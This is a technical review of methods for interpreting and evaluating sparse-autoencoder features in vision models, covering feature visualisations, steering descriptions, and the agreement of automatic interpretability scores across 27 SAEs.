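| Hypothetical feature | Rate per patch | Rate per image | Limit of 1% of patches | Limit of 0.1% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare marking, 5 patches in 1 image out of 2,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% | Kept | Kept |
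| White tail, 10 patches in 1 image out of 10 | 0.39% | 10% | Kept | Excluded |
| Bird's body, 60 patches in every image | 23% | 100% | Excluded | Excluded |

The benchmark seems more likely to have used the 1% limit. The appendix describes the benchmark using the same categories as its table of dense and dead features. The rules for choosing pairs also require the more active photograph to be above the feature's 85th percentile of activation. If a feature fired on fewer than 0.1% of images, every image that activated it would be above the 99.9th percentile of the whole collection, so the rule would have no effect.

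Under the 1% limit, the filter removes between 363 and 544 features from each SAE, or about 2% to 3% of the dictionary. These could include a general feature for birds or one for the left side of an image. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about common features, and none about features that mainly fire on the background. Researchers studying such features may need to explain the high firing rate or misleading heatmap.

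### Pictures for class-token features

The decoder accepts only patch vectors, so it can't render an edit to the class token as an image. Gu and colleagues therefore trained another SAE on DINOv3's final class token and looked for patch features that influence each class-token feature.

Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the class-token feature's activation with respect to the vector at patch $p$. The influence of patch feature $k$ there is $q_{p,k} = g_p \cdot w_k$, and its score over the selected patches is

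$$\sigma_k = \sum_p \big|z_{p,k}\,q_{p,k}\big| .$$

A patch feature needs some influence and some activation to score highly. When Gu and colleagues ranked features by influence alone and took the top 128, 96% were inactive on all the selected patches. The method keeps the highest-scoring features and moves each patch along the sum of their decoder directions, weighted by $q_{p,k}$.

In a test with 128 class-token features on NABirds, they compared this with moving the patches directly along the gradient. At one strength, the direct edit changed the target activation by 342.5 inside the encoder, but by −18.5 after decoding and re-encoding, and the picture had collapsed into large changes of colour and lighting. An edit of the same size using 256 patch features changed the activation by 99.8 inside the encoder and by 33.9 after the round trip. A large effect inside a model can therefore disappear,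 or even reverse, after the edit is decoded into an image.

With this method, 87.0% of edits moved the class-token feature in the intended direction, compared with 64.4% for patch features. The two figures measure different things because the method chooses the edits differently. For a class-token feature, it uses the gradient to find an edit that should raise the activation in that particular image. For a patch feature, it adds more of the decoder direction. The class-token picture is therefore closer to a synthetic visualisation that takes one step from a photograph, using only directions in the SAE's dictionary.

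The picture may also combine many properties. In one example, raising a feature gradually changed a bird's neck from brown to grey with black spots. The patch features behind such a change can separately affect colour, shape and the presence of an object, so we can't conclude from the picture that the class-token feature represents a single thing. For all three class-token features that Gu and colleagues decomposed in detail, the most important patch feature was an Elsewhere feature that still fired on the bird, but more weakly than on the background.

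### Icons made with a diffusion model

Daujotas (2024) had made pictures from SAE features two years earlier, in *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*. Daujotas trained an SAE with 163,840 features on CLIP's vectors for whole images. To draw a feature, Daujotas changed its activation in the vector of a standard template image and added back the SAE's reconstruction error. Kandinsky 2.2, an open-source image generator that takes CLIP vectors as input, then turned the resulting vector into a picture, which Daujotas called an icon.

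A person judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 icons clearly showed the intended change. This is encouraging, but the person knew what intervention had been made, so the task was much easier than predicting activations on similar photographs. Daujotas also used 7.5 times the feature's highest recorded activation, so the icons exaggerate its effect beyond what any photograph in the dataset had produced.

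Some icons hardly differed from the template, and their features tended to represent text or fine compression artefacts. The generator may be unable to draw such details from a CLIP vector, so the lack of visible change could be due to the generator as much as the feature.

Daujotas also had Google's Gemini label features from their top images together with their icons. A reviewer rated 63% of 200 labels as good or great. Daujotas didn't compare these with labels made from top images alone, so the rating doesn't show how much the icons contributed. A reader suggested removing a feature from its own top images and generating the resulting images, and Gu and colleagues later did something similar.

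Gu and colleagues prefer their decoder partly because an image generator builds a picture over many steps, which makes it harder to know whether a detail comes from the edited feature. Their decoder produces the picture in a single pass and keeps the original layout, which makes comparisons easier. Both methods still rely on a network that has learned what images usually look like.

### Descriptions of a steered blank image

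Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, describe a feature in words instead of a picture. They give a blank white image to a model that accepts images and text, add a multiple of the feature's decoder direction at every position in its image encoder, and ask the model what it sees. The method uses no top images, so the description can't pick up things that merely accompany the feature in a dataset.

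They tested explanations by giving them to an image generator. For Google's Gemma 3, images generated from steering descriptions activated the feature more than random photographs did in 67.5% of cases. This rose to 79.1% for descriptions of top images with heatmaps, and to 83.8% when the model saw those images and steering together. Steering, like the edited bird pictures, was most useful alongside photographs.

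Steering along random directions gave 43.9%, so the descriptions depend on the feature. But without steering, the largest version of Gemma 3 described the blank image as a bird in flight, while two smaller versions correctly described a white space. A steering description that mentions a bird should therefore be compared with the same model's description without steering.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked at 300 features for which steering and top images gave very different results. For Gemma 3, they counted cases in which steering produced a description of the background but the other evidence produced a description of an animal.

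| Evidence given to the language model | Inactive patches hidden | Heatmap over the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Top images | 23 of 300 | 125 of 300 |
| Top images with steering | 12 of 300 | 116 of 300 |

Hiding the inactive patches removed most of the animal descriptions, but adding steering to a heatmap removed few. The 300 features were chosen because the methods gave different results for them, so these figures don't show how common the problem is across the dictionary.

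One feature's top images led to a description of a bird on a branch among blossoms, while steering produced thin, intertwined branches with berries. The generator test can miss this kind of error because an image generated from the first description will contain a branch, which may make the feature fire even though the bird is irrelevant.

Ferrando and colleagues treat the background descriptions as correct because they match the areas where the features fire. That is reasonable for a feature that responds to branches, but an Elsewhere feature would also match "grass" closely, even though it would stop firing if the animal were covered. To decide between the two descriptions, someone would have to remove the bird from the photograph and measure the activation on the branches again.

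## Scoring 27 vision autoencoders: whether the measures agree

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, so judging each one by looking at pictures takes a long time. A program could score them much faster, but the scores would be useful only if they agreed with a careful look. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several automatic measures on 27 SAEs and found that most hardly agree with one another.

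The 27 SAEs cover every combination of three SAE types, three vision models and three datasets. The models are DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT). The datasets are Caltech 101 (photographs of objects), CUB and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each SAE has 12,288 features and reads patch vectors from the model's last layer. The SAE types are the plain SAE (with a ReLU and an L1 penalty), TopK and Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit picks the feature whose direction best fits the patch vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this 100 times on what remains.

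### How alike the activating images are

The monosemanticity score, which Pach et al. introduced, measures how similar a feature's activating images are.

1. Run $n$ images through the vision model and the SAE, and rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image $i$ $a_i$.
2. Run the same images through a separate encoder and calculate the cosine similarity $s_{il}$ of each pair.
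3. Average the similarities, giving each pair a weight of $a_i a_l$.

The formula in both papers is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne l} a_i\, a_l\, s_{il} .$$

A pair of images counts fully only if both activate the feature strongly, so nobody has to decide how many top images to include. But the formula divides by the number of pairs, not by their total weight, so it gives low scores to features that rarely fire. The table shows two hypothetical features and 1,000 images. Each feature's activation is 1 on the images where it fires and 0 elsewhere.

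| Feature | Similarity of its images | Score from the formula | Score divided by total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on 20 images | 0.9 | 0.0003 | 0.9 |
| Fires on 500 images | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

With the formula, the feature with the more varied images scores about 70 times higher. Pach et al. report scores of up to 1.00. The formula could give such a score only if every image activated the feature fully and all the images were nearly identical, so Pach et al. probably divided by the total weight. The scores of Chiaburu and colleagues run from 0.0004 to 0.106, which fits the formula as written.

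Pach et al. checked their score against human judgement in 1,000 comparisons. Participants saw the top 16 images for each of two features (or ordinary neurons) and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the pair's scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

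The researchers balanced the pairs so that large differences in score were about as common as small ones. In SAEs like those in the study, however, the scores have a standard deviation of less than 0.2, so two randomly chosen features would typically differ by about 0.2 or less. Agreement for differences around 0.2 was between 66% and 71%. The score therefore separates very coherent features from very mixed ones well, but is a weak guide to which of two ordinary features is more coherent.

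The participants judged how alike the images looked, which is also what the score measures. A high score is good evidence that a feature's top images share something, but it doesn't show what the feature responds to. The DINOv2 feature that fires around rabbits could score highly because its images all show rabbits.

### Predicting activations from a name

The autointerpretability score tests whether a description of a feature can predict its activations. Researchers first developed it for language models, where each activation belongs to a piece of text. To use it on images, Chiaburu and colleagues turned the images into text.

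1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and have LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts images and text, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
2. Find the ten images with the highest average activation. Give a language model the captions from five of them, with the feature's activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the feature responds to.
3. Give the language model this explanation and the captions from the other five top images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each of the 160 squares.
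4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions are no help.

Shuffling the captions reduced the average score for one SAE from 0.35 to −0.01, so the method depends on what the captions describe.

An explanation can be too broad and still score well. Suppose a feature fires only on a dog's nose, which covers two squares in each of the five top images. The explanation "dog's nose" could score 1. The explanation "dog" might lead the model to predict the same activation in eight squares of each image, including the two with the nose. If none of the random images shows a dog, the correlation is about 0.45, higher than the average for any of the 27 SAEs. Broad explanations are less likely to score well on Gu and colleagues' image-pair benchmark, because the two photographs in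 each pair are similar.

One of the published examples has a related problem. The language model labelled a feature as responding mainly to green vegetation, and the score was 0.76. But the captions it was given included one for a square of grass, with an activation of 5, and one for a square of blue sky, with an activation of 6. The feature may respond to whatever is behind the bird, and most of the backgrounds may happen to be green.

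A low score can also be misleading. With DINOv2, each square covers about 16 patches, so averaging dilutes a response to something small. Captions lose more detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the resulting explanations use generic terms. A feature for a particular feather pattern could be obvious to a person and still get a low score because no caption mentions the pattern. The average score also depends on the language model, ranging from 0.20 to 0.35 on the same SAE across six versions of Google's Gemma.

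The averages also cover only 200 features per SAE, or 1.6% of the dictionary. After removing features that rarely fired, the researchers chose those with the highest average activation over the whole dataset. This choice favours features that cover large areas of many images, such as water, so we learn little about rare ones. In one Matching Pursuit SAE, 36 of the 200 features had no score because the predicted and true activations were zero in every test square.

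### Averages from 27 SAEs

The table gives the range of average scores for each type of SAE, with the overall average for autointerpretability in brackets.

| SAE type | Features active per patch | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | About 6,100 | 0.003 to 0.106 | 0.15 to 0.35 (0.26) |
| TopK | About 2,400 | 0.002 to 0.058 | 0.02 to 0.16 (0.08) |
| Matching Pursuit | 100 | 0.0004 to 0.015 | 0.28 to 0.43 (0.35) |

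Chiaburu and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.6 or more, positive or negative, as strong. All the correlations below, calculated from the averages they published, are weaker than that. Density is the share of features active on a patch, and reconstruction is the share of variance the SAE reproduces.

| Measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity and autointerpretability | −0.33 |
| Density and monosemanticity | 0.48 |
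| Density and autointerpretability | −0.18 |
| Reconstruction and monosemanticity | −0.18 |
| Reconstruction and autointerpretability | 0.22 |

An SAE can reconstruct well and still score poorly. Every SAE reproduced at least 89% of the variance, including the TopK SAE with an autointerpretability score of 0.02.

The correlation between density and autointerpretability is easier to misread, because a correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and these two don't follow one. The sparsest SAE type scored highest on autointerpretability, and the type with intermediate density scored lowest. SAE type accounts for about 77% of the variation in the 27 autointerpretability averages, so the design of an SAE seems to matter a great deal, even though density alone is a poor predictor.

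Each point in these correlations is an entire SAE, so the correlations show that the measures rank SAEs differently, but not whether they agree on the ranking of features within an SAE. Two scores could put the features within every SAE in the same order and still have unrelated averages. Someone choosing between two features in one dictionary needs to know whether the scores agree on individual features.

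The monosemanticity formula could also explain some of the disagreement. For every combination of model and dataset, the plain SAE scored highest on monosemanticity and Matching Pursuit lowest. Their density follows the same order, as we would expect from a formula that gives low scores to features that rarely fire. Raw DINOv2 neurons, which are almost never exactly zero, scored slightly higher on monosemanticity than the plain SAE's features (0.060 against 0.050) but lower on autointerpretability (0.28 against 0.35).

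The scores also depend on which separate encoder compares the images. Chiaburu and colleagues used SigLIP for ViT's features, ViT for DINOv2's, and DINOv2 for SigLIP's. For every SAE type and dataset, the scores were highest with SigLIP and lowest with DINOv2. Pach et al. found an even larger effect when they replaced DINOv2 with CLIP, which raised the average score for CLIP's own neurons from 0.01 to 0.48. The correlation of −0.33 combines scores from different encoders, which are on different scales, so it is weak evidence against the monosemanticity score itself.

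### Whether the result applies to sparser SAEs

Most of these SAEs are far denser than the ones researchers usually interpret. The patch vectors have 384 or 768 numbers, while the plain SAEs use about 6,100 active features to reconstruct each vector. With suitable directions, 769 features are enough to reconstruct any vector of 768 numbers exactly, even if activations can't be negative. An SAE with thousands of active features therefore has little need to learn efficient or meaningful directions.

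The plain SAEs' 50% density suggests that their L1 penalty had almost no effect. Their encoders include batch normalisation, which initially centres each feature's values on zero. The ReLU then removes the negative values, which would leave roughly half of the features active even without a penalty.

Their decoders may hardly have learned anything either. The greatest similarity between any two decoder directions was 0.3146 in all three plain SAEs for DINOv2, and 0.2111 in all six for SigLIP and ViT. We wouldn't expect dictionaries trained on different datasets and models to match to four decimal places. Random vectors with this many dimensions would typically give about 0.29 and 0.20. Most likely, the SAEs in each group started with the same random directions and training barely changed them. If so, a third of the comparison doesn't test learned dictionaries, although the encoders could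 still have learned when each feature should fire.

This also weakens a more theoretical result. Chiaburu and colleagues found that sparser SAEs had decoder directions further from perpendicular, contrary to what the usual theory of SAEs suggests. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the plain SAEs would produce this pattern if their directions had stayed random.

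Only the nine Matching Pursuit SAEs are about as sparse as those in most other studies. Among them, the correlation between monosemanticity and autointerpretability is 0.02, but with so few SAEs the 95% interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.67. The scores also still come from three different encoders. We therefore don't know how well the two measures agree for sparse SAEs.

Pach et al. did find that monosemanticity clearly increased with sparsity. They trained each SAE on one vector per image. Reducing the number of active features from 50 to one raised the average monosemanticity score from 0.07 to 0.37, while the share of variance reconstructed fell from 75% to 31%. The 27 SAEs showed the opposite pattern, and differences in how the score was calculated may be enough to explain this.

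### What the user study can support

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared the language model's predictions with those of 16 people. They had recruited 21 but removed those whose explanations were missing or very vague. Each person studied two Matching Pursuit features for DINOv2 on bird photographs, one that responded to branches and one that responded to water. They saw five images with the activations marked, then predicted low, medium or high activation for the squares in ten more. Most participants recognised both branches and water.

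| Feature | Language model's score | Average participant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

The researchers then scored the predictions for each image separately. They excluded six of the 20 images because the feature had zero activation in every square. Across the other 14, the correlation between the model's and the participants' scores was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The model's scores would account for under 2% of the variation in the participants' scores at the lower end of that interval and about 75% at the upper end.

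The interval also treats the 14 images as independent, but they come from only two features. Both the model and the participants did better on water than on branches, and this difference could produce some of the correlation.

The result suggests that images that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. It can't show that features with higher autointerpretability scores are easier for people to understand, because two features are too few to test a ranking. Both features also have simple names that captions are likely to mention. A better test would use several dozen features with a range of scores, including some whose subject is hard to put into words.

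### Coherent images from random directions

A feature's top images can be coherent even if the SAE has learned very little. A vision model usually gives similar images similar activation vectors, so the images furthest along a random direction may have something in common. Among thousands of random directions, some will point towards a group of very similar images.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this mainly on language models. They compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept part of the SAE at or near its random starting values during training. A language model named each feature from up to 15 texts, then predicted whether each of 100 other texts would activate it. Half of those texts did, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The ordinary SAE averaged 0.90, while a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their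 starting values averaged 0.88.

However, the directions could still learn while staying "close" to their starting points, because each only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. For example, if $r$ is the random starting direction and $f$ is a meaningful direction perpendicular to it, then $0.8r + 0.6f$ satisfies this limit. Its similarity to $f$ is 0.6, while a random direction in a space of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

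A feature's top examples also depend on its encoder, not its decoder, so the version with fixed random encoder directions is more relevant. Only about 30% of that version's features scored above 0.7, which suggests that training usually matters for interpretability, but that a substantial minority of random directions still look meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined CLIP, using SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had trained on four layers. They compared images at four levels of activation from these SAEs with images from completely random SAEs. Some trained features in two of the layers had clearer themes, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from random SAEs was "not always sharp". They made this comparison by eye, so it gives no rate, but it means a few coherent galleries are weak evidence that an SAE has found the units a vision model uses. A coherent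 gallery from a random direction can still accurately show which images lie along that direction.

### Checking features against labels and controlled changes

Random directions do much worse when the test requires a match with known categories. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that places ImageNet's classes in larger groups such as dogs and animals. For each feature, they found the smallest group containing every class on which the feature fires. Coverage is the share of that group's ImageNet classes on which the feature fires.

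A feature that fires on all 118 dog classes and nothing else has a coverage of 1. Coverage distinguishes it from a feature that fires equally on 118 unrelated classes, which label entropy can't do. However, a single unrelated class can sharply lower coverage. If the dog feature also fires on lorries, and the smallest group containing both has all 1,000 classes, coverage falls to 0.12. A feature that fires on only one class always scores 1.

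Olson and colleagues tested SAEs on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers. Of 491,520 SAE features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with six of an equal number of random directions and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original neurons. Training clearly made a difference, but these features are only about 0.1% of the total. The rest can still be meaningful, since a feature for motion blur or for Italy would have low coverage because neither corresponds to a group of ImageNet classes.

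When a feature has a coherent set of whale photographs, high coverage adds evidence that it fires on different kinds of whale and not on other classes. It doesn't show whether the feature responds to the whale or the sea around it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) investigate this kind of question by changing one property of an image.

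The evaluation first matches features to properties that people have labelled, such as a striped belly. Several features can share a property, so the method looks for a small set that matches it together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bird photographs show a striped belly. One feature fires on 60 of these and nothing else, and another fires on 30 of the remaining 40 plus five photographs without a striped belly. The table uses the F1 score, which combines the share of firings that are correct (here 90 of 95) with the share of striped bellies found (90 of 100).

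| Features | Correct firings | Striped bellies found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Both features | 95% | 90% | 0.92 |

The first feature's top images could all show striped bellies, but it would miss 40% of them. A coherent gallery doesn't reveal these misses.

The features matched to striped bellies could still be responding to something that usually accompanies such bellies. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one labelled property, such as a belly that is solid in one image and striped in the other. A pair scores +1 if the matched features are all inactive on the solid belly and at least one fires on the striped one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The average over many pairs shows how reliably the features respond to the property.

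In Klotz and colleagues' comparison, only the matching and image-pair scores reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better but could respond less reliably to the controlled changes. Having more features makes a good match by chance more likely, so they also subtract the matching score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

This test gives stronger evidence than a coherent gallery, but it works only for properties that people have labelled and that an image generator can change cleanly. It also ignores how strongly a feature fires, so a feature whose activation falls from 5 to 1 when the stripes disappear counts as unchanged.
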